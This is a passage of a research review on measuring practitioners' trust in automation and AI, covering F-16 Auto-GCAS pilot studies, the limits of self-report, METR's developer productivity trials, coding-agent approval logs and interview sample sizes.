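A fighter pilot who becomes disoriented, or loses consciousness under high acceleration, can fly a sound aircraft into the ground. Earlier systems gave a warning, but an unconscious pilot can't respond to one. Auto-GCAS takes control when a crash is imminent, rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and hands the aircraft back. Pilots can turn it off. It is older automation that joined the fleet in September 2014 after decades of development, as Lachance reported in *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems* (2015).

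*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) lists the system's three design principles in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions comes last because pilots will turn off a system that keeps interrupting them, and then it cannot prevent any collisions.

The engineers therefore needed to know how late an automatic pull-up had to be for pilots not to resent it. Test pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up when they reached their own limit of comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. From these flights the team worked out a "nuisance budget" of 1.5 seconds, the time between when pilots stop regarding a pull-up as a nuisance and the last moment the aircraft can still clear the ground. Suppose a diving F-16 must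 begin to pull up within ten seconds to clear a ridge. Pilots would object to an automatic pull-up in the first eight and a half seconds, so Auto-GCAS waits until those have passed.

Earlier attempts had defined a nuisance by height above the ground. Time works better because, at the same height, a pilot has much less time in a steep dive than in a shallow one.

The pilot can also see a pull-up coming. Two chevrons appear at the left and right of the head-up display, the transparent screen in front of the pilot, and move towards each other as the danger grows, meeting when the pull-up begins. British signallers' route-setting software gave them no such cue.

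### Fifteen test pilots

The first stage took place before Auto-GCAS was in service. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* (Koltai, Ho and colleagues, 2014) gives the fullest account of it. Fifteen experimental test pilots, aged 28 to 65, filled in an online questionnaire and then gave interviews based on their answers. All had flown with Auto-GCAS at least once, and their median experience with it was two and a half years. The researchers also watched test missions and went to pilots' conferences and social events.

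These pilots cared most that the system did not interfere. They said it never pulled up sooner than they would have. They also valued its reliability and its use of a manoeuvre they had learned in training. Many trusted it somewhat before they had flown with it, because they respected the engineers and managers who had built it.

Sixty-four percent of the pilots said they would be comfortable with a system that did the whole job and told them afterwards what it had done. Koltai and colleagues had reason to expect pilots to dislike a machine that took over, because they are trained to rely on themselves. The pilots with the least exposure to Auto-GCAS were the least comfortable with the idea. Many pilots also described Auto-GCAS as a benefit to other pilots and did not mention their own safety. One said, "a pilot does not go out thinking he is going to crash". The researchers worry that this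 attitude could lead to disuse.

The chevrons caused the most argument. Supporters said they gave a pilot the chance to pull up before the system did. Opponents feared that pilots would use them to judge how close to the ground they could safely fly. Three of the 15 pilots said that having Auto-GCAS would change how pilots fly, and one of them said he was already more comfortable flying lower. The design assumes that pilots will fly as they did before. If they take more risks because they see the system as a safety net, they may lose some of the protection it gives them.

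Koltai and colleagues acknowledged that pilots who helped develop the system might view it too favourably. They proposed a simulator experiment in which only some pilots would see the chevrons, to test whether the pilots who saw them flew lower.

### The first year with operational pilots

Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, report on the first year of research with F-16 pilots in ordinary service. They used semi-structured interviews, which follow a list of topics but let the interviewer pursue whatever the pilot raises. The topics included how pilots' opinions had developed, how well they understood the system, what stories they had heard about it, and whether it had changed their behaviour.

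Most pilots received the system well. They kept what Ho and colleagues call a healthy scepticism, and their trust grew when they heard that it had saved lives. When something went wrong, they tended to blame the hardware, which protected their trust in the system's logic.

Two findings surprised the researchers. First, pilots did not think an activation harmed anyone's reputation. Koltai and colleagues had found that some people in the Air Force believed such crashes "weed out the weak", so a pilot whom the software had rescued might have expected to lose others' respect. Second, the chevrons could change how pilots flew on operations, as some test pilots had predicted.

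Ho and colleagues conclude that pilots generally trusted the system appropriately. That is hard to establish from interviews, because it requires knowing both what pilots thought of the system and how well it performed. In *Trust Research in AFRL*, a summary of the whole project, Lyons (2021) notes that little was known about activations outside testing when the research began.

The survey of 142 operational pilots, from the same first year, measured their attitudes to Auto-GCAS and several psychological traits. Lyons reports that trust varied widely and was "moderate at best". Three factors were independently related to trust: how well pilots thought the system performed, how much they thought it benefited them, and their "perfect automation schema", a general expectation that automation will be close to flawless.

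Only about one in ten of the 142 pilots had experienced an activation, so most were rating a system they had never seen activate. Their answers reflect its reputation and their general attitudes more than experience. Many also knew little about the system. Rules differed between units, and some units flew with the system off, so whether it was on did not always depend on the pilot's trust.

### Three years of answers

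The researchers returned for two more years.

| Year | Survey | Interviews | Trust, in Lyons's summary | Pilots who had experienced an activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142 | 168 | Highly variable, moderate at best | About 10% |
| 2 | 100 | 131 | Moderate to high | About 20% |
| 3 | 77 | 103 | Very high and universal | About 34% |

Lyons attributes much of the rise to rescues, or "saves", especially one that pilots could watch on video. In May 2016 a foreign student training with the Arizona Air National Guard lost consciousness in flight, and the system flew the aircraft clear of the ground. *Automation saves another pilot* (2016), published by the pilots' association AOPA, reported that the Air Force had declassified the cockpit video. By the third year the video was "kind of legendary", in Lyons's words.

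A video of a save shows that the system can work, but not how often it fails or interferes. Pilots had few better sources, because near-crashes are so rare that even in the third year two-thirds of pilots had never experienced an activation. Training helped by having pilots use a related function that lets them trigger a recovery themselves, so they could get used to the manoeuvre without nearly crashing.

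Trust rose even though pilots had become increasingly concerned in the second year about a new kind of nuisance. By the third year they understood it, could predict it, and knew that a fix was coming. Lyons's team had been passing its results to the system's engineers, so the research may have helped to raise the trust it was measuring. The three years of results therefore do not show how trust develops when nobody is collecting complaints and acting on them.

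The chevrons had meanwhile become part of training and operations for strafing, in which a pilot dives towards a target on the ground and fires at it. Lyons lists this as a sign that pilots had accepted the system. It could also be the behaviour that worried the test pilots. To find out, researchers would need to compare how low pilots flew on strafing runs before and after they had the chevrons, relying more on flight records than on interviews.

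The table is also limited because Lyons does not say whether the same pilots took part each year. If they did, many must have changed their minds. Otherwise, some of the rise could have come from turnover, as sceptics left and new pilots arrived who had learned about Auto-GCAS in training. The falling number of respondents could also have skewed the results, since pilots who had lost interest in the system may have been less likely to answer a third survey.

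### Remembered change and recorded change

Dorton and Harper also found that trust rose with time, but they learned this from single interviews. Among the intelligence professionals they interviewed, trust lost in an incident tended to recover, usually because people assumed the system had since improved. Dorton and Harper call this trust self-repairing or buoyant because it recovers without anyone trying to restore it.

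The F-16 pilots had better grounds for their growing trust because they had heard about real saves and a fix. An analyst who assumes a tool has improved may well be right, since developers do fix things. But unless the analyst checks, trust will recover just as much in a tool that nobody has changed.

Some of the recovery may also come from how the interviews work. Anyone who picks an incident that lowered their trust starts from a low point. If trust goes up and down for many reasons, a later rating will probably be higher, whether or not anything has repaired that trust.

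People asked about change in a single interview also answer with hindsight, as with the "before" ratings in the MITRE interviews. Eleven of the test pilots marked their first and latest levels of trust in Auto-GCAS on a graph, against what they thought the system could do. By their own marks, most began by trusting it too little and ended slightly below the ideal line. The graph records what 11 people believed about their own past, so it can't confirm that their trust became better calibrated. The line also represents perceived capability, so a pilot who was wrong about the system could still have put a mark exactly on it.

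People can misremember simpler things than how much they trusted a system. During the same research, Koltai and colleagues came across pilots who believed they had flown with Auto-GCAS but had actually flown with other systems with similar names.

Contacting participants repeatedly lets researchers collect each rating before the participant knows what comes next. *Missing Pieces* (2024) is a field study of gig drivers who used an AI tool that recommended when to work. The researchers measured trust when drivers first saw a recommended schedule, before they had acted on it, and then sent them a short survey at the end of each working day. An interviewer who met the drivers only at the end of the study could not have collected that first rating, because the drivers would already have tried the tool.

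In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), eight people recorded 182 of their conversations with language models over two weeks. They rated the answers at the time and later reconsidered their ratings. Trust changed most clearly, and it mostly fell. Some participants had run the code or cooked the recipe and seen the result, while others had checked the answer against another source. This decline is the opposite of buoyant trust, perhaps because these participants found out how the advice had turned out, whereas Dorton and Harper's interviewees mostly made assumptions about the outcome. With eight participants, this is only suggestive, and being asked to reconsider may itself have prompted some of the doubts.

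### Long-run studies of newer AI

*Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2025) studied logistics experts who had worked with an AI planning system for several years, some of them since its introduction. The experts came to trust the system although they knew it made mistakes. Performance mattered to them, but so did transparency, the system's consistency, and their own values about dealing with other people. The researchers relied on interviews and did not observe the experts over those years, so the study is good evidence about why experienced users trust the system now, but weaker evidence about the order in which their reasons developed.

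Records made at the time can help researchers study how trust changed. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (2025) reviews more than 200 hours of flight testing between 2021 and 2023 on an aircraft that can fly with or without a pilot in control. Test records preserve what happened on a given flight, even if the crew has since forgotten it. However, the records were not made to measure trust, so researchers have to infer it.

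Studies that surveyed people repeatedly have found different trends. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) surveyed students three times about a coding assistant. Nearly half trusted it more after an introductory lecture session and 17 percent trusted it less, but decreases became more common after extended use. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people found a chatbot more competent and useful with each session, whichever version they used. One possible reason is that code often fails visibly, while chatbot users may never learn that an answer was wrong. Neither study involved practitioners doing their jobs.

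A single question about trust can also hide changes in different directions, because someone whose overall rating stayed the same might have become both more impressed by AI and more worried about it. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people three times and found that they came to see AI as more reliable, while their views about data safety and about the ethics of using AI shifted separately.

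The user's abilities may also change. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) points out that long studies examine whether people rely on AI appropriately over time, but not whether they can still reason without it. If a planner gradually forgets how to plan by hand, they may trust the software more partly because they are less able to notice its mistakes. Researchers could check by giving planners a few problems to solve unaided at the start and end of a study.

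### When the system changes during the study

The logistics experts in Kahr and colleagues' study valued consistency, among other things, but users of language models often don't get it. *The Moving Target* (2026) examined four families of open-source chat models and found gaps of zero to nine months between generations. At that pace, a hospital that always installed the latest model would change it at least once during a year-long study, and possibly several times. The paper is about benchmark scores for how trustworthy a model is, but its advice to date each score and treat it as applying to only one version also applies to measurements of people's trust.

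A new version of a model can behave differently from the old one. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) tested whether language models favour advice from people or from algorithms. When the researchers repeated the experiments with newer models from the same families, the models showed almost none of the earlier average preference when asked directly, and they were better at betting on the adviser with the stronger record. A practitioner who has spent months learning where an assistant goes wrong may find that some of those lessons no longer apply after an update.

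Practitioners may not know that an AI system has been updated. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) reports that people who use chatbots for emotional support typically have no say in updates and no record of what an update altered. Those who do know about an update may misjudge it. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which users often kept trusting a system after an update made it worse, and other work suggesting that people assume by default that updates are improvements. Dorton and Harper's interviewees made the same assumption, so buoyant trust could be a particular risk with software that changes often.

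Updates also make it harder to explain a change in trust. If researchers follow a hospital's AI scribe for a year and see doctors' trust fall in July, the doctors may have gradually discovered its weaknesses, or a new version in late June may have introduced new ones. If every doctor received the new version on the same day, researchers will struggle to separate the two explanations using interviews alone, especially if nobody mentioned the update.

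At a minimum, the researchers could keep a dated log of versions. They could also run the same recorded consultations through the scribe every month to see whether its notes had got better or worse, and talk to doctors soon after each update. If the hospital agreed to give half the clinics the new version a month early, the researchers could compare the two halves. Keeping one version for the whole year would give the cleanest results, but by December the doctors would be describing their trust in a scribe that most other hospitals had already replaced.

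## Do practitioners' accounts of their trust match what they do?

Much of the evidence on trust at work consists of people describing themselves. Sometimes their descriptions match their behaviour. For example, the rail signallers who rated their software more highly also intervened less. But *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), a review of earlier research, found that the correlation between people's trust in automation and how much they depend on it was quite low on average.

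People can describe their trust accurately even when their behavior doesn't match it. An F-16 pilot may trust Auto-GCAS completely but belong to a unit that flies with it switched off. Some of the mismatch could still come from inaccurate accounts, and a researcher who has only an interview usually cannot tell how much.

### How an account can mislead

People remember dramatic events best. If an interviewer asks an analyst for an event that defined their trust in a search tool, the analyst will probably describe the day it failed in front of a commander, even if routine use did more to shape that trust.

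Vivid memories can also be wrong. The morning after the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, the psychologists Ulric Neisser and Nicole Harsch asked students how they had heard the news. More than two years later they asked the students again, and many confidently gave a different story.

People may also make up explanations for their behaviour afterwards without realising it. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence of this in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one study, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them when the researchers suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own behaviour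 using a general theory of what would make someone act that way, so an outsider with the same theory would give the same explanation.

Most people would agree that an AI system ought to explain itself, so "it never told me why" is a ready answer when an interviewer asks why they stopped trusting one. Explainability was among the most prominent factors in Dorton and Harper's research with intelligence staff. Some of those participants may have reported what really changed their minds, while others may have given a reason that seemed sensible, and it would be hard to tell which from the transcripts.

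People also adapt their answers to the listener. Wang and colleagues were all at Microsoft Research when they interviewed 17 developers about coding assistants. Microsoft owns GitHub, which makes Copilot. The developers worked for a large technology company that the paper doesn't name. If it was Microsoft, they were discussing their employer's product with colleagues. They still criticised Copilot. One had to "fight with Copilot" to get rid of unwanted suggestions, and another worried about losing their "programming muscles". It may be harder to admit to a colleague that you accept code without reading it than to criticise a product, since the admission reflects badly on you.

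### What people may remember well

Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people often know what they were paying attention to, what they felt and what they planned to do, but doubted people's reports of what had caused their behaviour. In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can report accurately on information they were attending to, especially during a task or just after it. They attributed many of the failures in Nisbett and Wilson's paper to questions about things that participants had never had in mind.

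This is a good defence of interviews about specific incidents. People can answer questions about what was on the screen, or what they did next, by recalling things they probably noticed at the time. To explain why they lost trust, they have to identify a cause. In the carrier incident, the Tactical Action Officer had just used the range and operating area to make a decision, and so could probably say reliably that these had ruled out the threat. The officer's belief that the false alarm destroyed their trust in the section is less reliable, because they may already have had a low opinion of the section.

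The neonatal nurses provide some of the best evidence for this defence. Some of the signs they recalled from particular cases were not yet in the medical literature, so they can't have been repeating a textbook theory. But the nurses were describing a skill they used constantly, while a practitioner may have only one trust incident to recall. The *Challenger* students also recalled a specific event, so being specific is not enough if the event happened long ago. This supports Klein and MacGregor's preference for incidents from the previous three months.

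### Developers who misjudged their own speed

Researchers can seldom compare a practitioner's opinion of an AI tool with a measurement from that person's own work. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, made this comparison in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 developers to work on software projects they had known for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 tasks they intended to do, and METR randomly assigned each one to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

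The developers predicted beforehand that AI would cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they estimated that it had done so by 20 percent. Tasks actually took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed. The confidence interval ran from 2 to 39 percent longer, so the developers were probably wrong even about the direction of the effect.

The developers' second estimate was close to their first, even though they had done all the work in between. They may have been reporting what they expected rather than what they experienced, much as Nisbett and Wilson would predict. The developers also timed the tasks themselves, so the trial compares two kinds of self-report, the times they recorded for each task and their overall impression at the end, which was badly wrong.

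METR's trial did not measure trust, but it is relevant to how developers decide what to trust. Wang and colleagues found that developers commonly judged a coding assistant by its practical benefits, often the time it saved or the code it contributed. One said they would consider giving up Copilot if it slowed them down. A developer in METR's trial could have followed the same rule and kept using a tool that was slowing them down, because they thought it was saving time. That developer could describe their trust accurately, and that trust would still be miscalibrated.

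The result is weaker evidence against incident interviews. To estimate how much time AI saved, a developer has to imagine doing the same task without it, rather than recall something that happened. A developer who estimates this wrongly may still remember correctly that the assistant deleted a file.

### METR's later results

The measured slowdown is out of date. A second trial, which began in August 2025, covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial now took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The 47 new developers took an estimated 4 percent less time, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more.

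METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger, because more developers were refusing to take part in a study where they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

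Although these refusals to work without AI are a nuisance in a productivity study, they are interesting data on reliance. Turning down paid work to avoid going without AI is better evidence of reliance than a high score on a questionnaire, though it doesn't show whether the reliance is justified.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speedup of 6 percent overall and 12 percent for tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The developers' predictions about particular tasks may therefore have been somewhat informative, even though the earlier group's overall estimate was so wrong. That fits the idea that people judge specific cases better than general effects, but the data have the same gaps as before, and the difference between the two estimates is small.

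METR also surveyed technical workers from February to April 2026, and 349 responded (METR, 2026). Their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast, but their median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times across three questions. Two of these questions should have produced roughly equivalent answers, but did not. METR looked closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. It could see public work from only two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

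METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. They may have been more accurate because they knew about the first trial, or they may have overcorrected for it. Their work may also differ from that of the other groups. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. If reading about a study can change people's answers, researchers who interview practitioners about trust should ask them what they have heard about the system as well as what they have seen it do.

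Self-reported time savings can also be lower than estimates based on records. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) examined 5,305 records of work with Claude Code, a coding agent, by seven members of its technical staff. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work without AI. Dividing this estimate by the time each person actually spent gave ratios from about 1.5 to 13. Several staff members also estimated their own time savings for a few days, and all their estimates were lower than those from the records.

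This time the people may have been closer to the truth. When the model's time estimates were checked against 34 human ones, the model's were usually longer. The model also tended to count a task as successful if the user just closed the session. The records accurately showed what people typed, but the time savings depended on a judgement about work that nobody had done.

### Records made at the time

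Researchers can rely less on participants' memory by collecting evidence closer to the event. In Wang and colleagues' study, for example, developers gathered screenshots in the week before their interviews. A screenshot records what Copilot suggested, so the interviewer can focus on what the developer thought of it. The interviews showed that trust varied with the stakes and complexity of the task, so a developer might trust the same tool for one job and not for another.

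The developers were looking for notable moments, so they were unlikely to record suggestions they accepted without thinking, the cases a researcher worried about overreliance would most want to see. Three of the 17 used Copilot only about once a month, so they might have had nothing to record in an ordinary week.

Diaries can cover less remarkable use. In *Generative Confidants*, Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) studied people who used chatbots for emotional support. The method would suit many workplaces, though these participants were not practitioners. For two weeks, they answered 12 questions within a few hours of each relevant conversation, and they could also upload the conversation. After interviewing them, the researchers had 92 diary entries, 75 chat transcripts and 24 interviews.

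The transcripts showed that the chatbots' language was consistently personalised, positive and persuasive, which participants might not have thought to mention. Volpato and colleagues think this language encouraged trust and discouraged people from remembering that they were talking to a machine. Participants could hardly report this kind of forgetting in an interview.

Diaries take effort, however, and only 24 of the 32 participants finished. Those who finished wrote fewer than four entries each on average, when the minimum was three. The other eight may have been busy, but they may also have lost trust in a chatbot and stopped using it, which would have left them with nothing to write about. Participants chose which conversations to upload, so they may have left out the most embarrassing ones.

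Thinking aloud removes the delay altogether. In *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools*, Gautam and Choi (2026) had 15 researchers, mostly doctoral students, think aloud as they used AI to explore literature and develop research ideas. Each session was a video call of 60 to 90 minutes. The AI's confident tone made it hard for participants to tell which answers most needed checking. Their trust depended on the context and was easily lost, and they developed their own ways to compensate for the tools' weaknesses.

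This is close to the kind of report that Ericsson and Simon defended, because participants were saying what they were thinking at that moment. But the sessions were less realistic than ordinary work. Participants chose their own AI tool for the first task, but after that they mostly used Research Rabbit, which finds papers through citation networks, and Elicit, which summarises them. They also knew that someone was recording them, and a doctoral student who checks every reference in front of an observer may check fewer when alone.

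Eye tracking can pick up behaviour that people do not put into words. *Let the Agent Do It?*, a 2026 study of how software practitioners handle agents' requests for permission, describes an eye-tracking experiment on code review in which developers' behaviour differed from what they said they intended to do. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, developers looked at code for longer and changed how they reviewed it when it was labelled as written by a language model, but they did not review it more thoroughly overall.

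### What the logs of coding agents show

Coding agents give researchers a new source of evidence about reliance. An agent can edit files and run commands, but it often has to ask the user first. The software can record each time the user approves a request, refuses it or interrupts the agent, so researchers don't have to depend on what users remember.

The AI company Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, has published several analyses of such records. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users with different amounts of experience. Blockchain News reported these figures from it:

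| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent acts without asking for approval | About 20% | Over 40% by 750 sessions |
| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | About 5% | About 9% |

A change in how these users supervise better explains why they both approve automatically and interrupt more often. If automatic approval showed trust and interruption showed distrust, they would be gaining and losing trust at the same time. Once users turn off approval requests, they can no longer stop the agent by refusing one, so they have to interrupt it. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users interrupted more often during complex tasks, which is what well-calibrated users would do if the agent made more mistakes on those tasks.

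Anthropic interprets the gradual growth in autonomy as a sign that users are coming to trust the agent. It adds that Claude Code asked for approval by default, so some of the change may come from people adjusting the settings to their taste as they get to know the product. People may also turn off approval requests because they are tired of them, and those who disliked the agent probably stopped using it long before their 750th session.

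A high approval rate is also hard to interpret. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that users approve 97 percent of requests, and suggests that reviewing them can become a habit. That may be right, but most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, as Anthropic says. If 97 percent of them were harmless, a perfectly careful user would approve 97 percent. To distinguish care from habit, researchers would need to know which requests were dangerous and whether users refused them. Anthropic also had a product decision to justify, since it was announcing that the agent would ask for fewer approvals by default.

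Making automatic mode the default makes later logs harder to use as evidence of trust. When the agent asked first by default, users had to choose to let it act by itself. Now a user may be in automatic mode only because they never opened the settings. A researcher comparing sessions from before and after the change could easily mistake the effect of the new default for a rise in trust.

These studies are far larger than an interviewer could manage. Another analysis by Anthropic covers about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. But that averages fewer than two sessions per person, so the sample contains little information about how any one person's behaviour changed.

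Approvals are also only part of how developers keep control of an agent. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that oversight begins when developers configure the agent and plan the work, and continues as they verify the results. A developer might restrict which files the agent can touch, approve everything it asks for, and then test the code thoroughly. A researcher who saw only the approval log could not tell this developer from one who approved everything without paying attention.

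*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that only 20 percent of developers logged or audited what their agents did, so few had records that would let them check their own impressions. How much freedom they gave an agent varied much more between developers than between activities, so personal habit seems to matter a great deal. The paper also suggests, as a hypothesis for others to test, that demanding supervision leads developers to approve code they don't fully understand.

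An interviewer with access to the logs could investigate this directly by picking a request that a developer approved the day before, showing it to them, and asking what they had looked at before approving it. The log would show what happened, so the developer would only need to recall what they had noticed. The interviewer could also choose routine approvals, which nobody would volunteer as critical incidents.

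### Is trust worth measuring?

If people's trust is hard to establish and only loosely related to what they do, researchers might do better to study behaviour alone. In *Trust Is Not a Virtue* (2022), Matthew Bolton argues against relying on the concept of trust. Dorton and Stanley, who cite him, describe the concern as being that many people who want to improve trust may really want to affect something else, such as adoption, reliance or safety. In the carrier incident, for example, the Navy needed the watchstander to check a worst-case label before reporting it. Doing so would have prevented the false alarm, whatever the watchstander felt about the software.

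Benk, Tolmeijer and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Value of Measuring Trust in AI* that problems with defining and measuring trust have made results inconsistent or hard to compare. They question how much a numerical trust score can contribute to designing systems for practical use.

Hoffman would still study trust, but as a process that changes over time, as he argues in *Trusting as an Emergent*. On this view, a single rating predicts behaviour poorly because it captures only one moment of that process. Diaries and repeated interviews would suit his approach better than a questionnaire at the end of a study. This does not fully answer Bolton, because an engineer who wants people to use a system safely still needs to know whether tracking their trust over time is more useful than tracking their actions.

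Dorton and Stanley reply that trust is useful because it affects several outcomes at once. They expect a developer tool built around reliance alone to apply to fewer situations, but accept that researchers could use the same methods to study reliance, adoption or safety.

This argument is reasonable for ELATE. An analyst who loses trust in a tool may stop using it, double-check it, or keep using it while warning colleagues about it. Asking about lost trust could elicit any of these accounts, while asking only whether the analyst stopped using the tool would miss the last two. The argument is less convincing as a reason to set targets for trust scores. Given the low correlation Patton and Wickens found, a company that raises its users' trust ratings cannot assume they will use the system more, let alone use it more wisely.

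The correlation between trust and reliance compares different people, but incident interviews mostly describe changes within one person. A cautious analyst and an enthusiastic one may use a tool equally often because their jobs require it, yet each may use it less after it fails. To find out how closely trust and reliance change together, researchers would need to collect trust ratings and usage logs from the same practitioners over the same months.

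## How many interviews are enough?

Following the same practitioners for months takes so much effort that such studies will usually be small, but many studies that interview each person only once are small too. Dorton and Harper had nine naval stories when they published their first counts, and Dorton and Stanley interviewed eight people for ELATE.

The number of interviews needed depends on what the researchers want to claim. One interview can establish that something has affected someone's trust. Listing most of the things that affect trust often takes dozens of interviews. Estimating how common each one is may take hundreds, with participants chosen at random.

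### The chance of missing a factor

A single case can show that a trust factor exists, because the claim is only that the factor can affect someone's trust. One of Dorton's participants lost trust in a system after learning how analysts had labelled its training data. If that account is accurate, learning how data was labelled can reduce trust, and 100 more interviews with people who never had that experience would not change this.

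Researchers cannot know in advance which interview will reveal a factor that affects trust. If a share p of practitioners would mention the factor when interviewed, each interview has a 1 − p chance of missing it, and the chance that n independent interviews all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a factor that 10 percent of practitioners would mention, the chance that eight interviews all miss it is 0.9⁸, or about 43 percent.

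| Share of people who would mention the factor | Missed by 8 interviews | Missed by 12 | Missed by 30 | Missed by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10% | 3% | Under 0.1% | Almost never |
| 10% | 43% | 28% | 4% | Almost never |
| 5% | 66% | 54% | 21% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 92% | 89% | 74% | 37% |

The bottom row matters in high-consequence domains, where a rare problem may be fatal. A team would need 299 interviews to have a 95 percent chance of hearing about such a problem at least once.

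Finding every factor takes more interviews than finding any particular one. If each of 20 factors would be mentioned by 10 percent of people, independently of the others, eight interviews would miss eight or nine factors on average. Thirty interviews would miss about one on average, but would have only a 42 percent chance of finding all 20. A 95 percent chance would take 57 interviews.

Estimating how common a factor is takes even more interviews. Understandability came up in eight of the nine naval stories, or 89 percent. The 95 percent Wilson interval, a standard margin of error for proportions that works fairly well in small samples, runs from about 57 to 98 percent, so understandability could matter in little more than half of such incidents or in nearly all of them. If it came up in 80 of 90 stories, the interval would narrow to between 81 and 94 percent.

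Usefulness came up in six of the nine stories, which gives an interval from 35 to 88 percent for the true share. Its rank below understandability depends on at most four stories that involved only one of the two factors. Predictability came up in none, which is compatible with a true share of up to about 28 percent.

All these figures assume random sampling, and none of the incident studies sampled at random. Dorton and Harper looked for people with suitable experience, and nobody has a complete list of the occasions on which analysts gained or lost trust to sample from. The intervals account for chance variation in a random sample but not for biased recruitment, so the real uncertainty is larger. The calculations also treat each interview as independent, but complaints from five colleagues about the same tool are closer to one observation than to five.

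The value of p also depends on the interviewer. If a factor has affected 20 percent of practitioners but only half of those would bring it up, p is 10 percent. Asking better questions can therefore help as much as doing more interviews.

### Saturation

Most interviewers do not make these calculations. They aim for saturation, the point at which further interviews stop yielding new themes. In *How Many Interviews Are Enough?*, Guest, Bunce and Johnson (2006) measured how soon they reached saturation in their interviews with 60 women at high risk of HIV, 30 in Ghana and 30 in Nigeria. The interviews were about how honestly people answer researchers' questions on sex. They coded the interviews in batches of six and counted the new codes each batch required.

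| Interviews | Country | New codes |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | Ghana | 80 |
| 7–12 | Ghana | 20 |
| 13–18 | Ghana | 5 |
| 19–24 | Ghana | 2 |
| 25–30 | Ghana | 2 |
| 31–36 | Nigeria | 2 |
| 37–42 | Nigeria | 0 |
| 43–48 | Nigeria | 1 |
| 49–54 | Nigeria | 1 |
| 55–60 | Nigeria | 1 |

The first 12 interviews produced 100 of the 109 codes for Ghana, or 92 percent, and interviews in a second country added only five more. Thirty-four of the 36 common codes had appeared within the first six interviews.

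Many researchers now overstate this paper's claim by citing it as proof that 12 interviews are enough. The women led fairly similar lives, and the interviewers asked all of them the same main questions in the same order. Guest and colleagues warned that 12 would probably be too few for a varied group or a vague topic, and suggested 12 per group when comparing groups. Dorton and Stanley's eight interviewees came from three fields.

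The 92 percent also depends on where the counting stopped. The first 12 interviews contained 88 percent of the codes found in all 60, but the figure would have been 100 percent if the researchers had stopped at 12. Any codes that would have appeared only after the 60th interview can't be counted. The first 12 contained only 82 percent of the codes that stayed rare, as expected from the formula.

Researchers who use broad codes also reach saturation sooner. A broad code such as "explainability" would probably turn up in the first or second interview about trust in AI, while a specific one such as "users can't tell whether red means that they should never go there" might turn up once in 100 interviews.

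Braun and Clarke, in *To saturate or not to saturate?*, have a deeper objection. They developed an interpretive approach called reflexive thematic analysis. They think researchers create themes by interpreting what people say, whereas saturation assumes that the themes are already in the transcripts and that a researcher can find them all. Codes can split, merge or disappear until the end of the analysis, and a researcher can always see something new in the same interviews. They suspect that many authors mention saturation mainly because reviewers and checklists require it.

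They also point out that saturation is almost inevitable if the themes come from the interview questions. Something similar can happen when the codes come from earlier literature, as Dorton and Harper's trust factors did. Researchers who keep to a fixed list will never find a new factor, however many people they interview.

The objection is weaker for practical findings. Whether users could see the raw data is fairly concrete, and a developer who wants a list of such factors can reasonably ask whether new ones are still appearing. The objection is stronger when researchers want to understand what losing trust is like. Braun and Clarke describe a 25-interview study by Hennink and colleagues that separated these two goals. The list of codes was stable after nine interviews, but understanding every aspect of the less common, more abstract issues took between 16 and 24, and for some issues even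 25 weren't enough. Trust is abstract, so a study of it may need the larger numbers even if its list of factors stops growing early.

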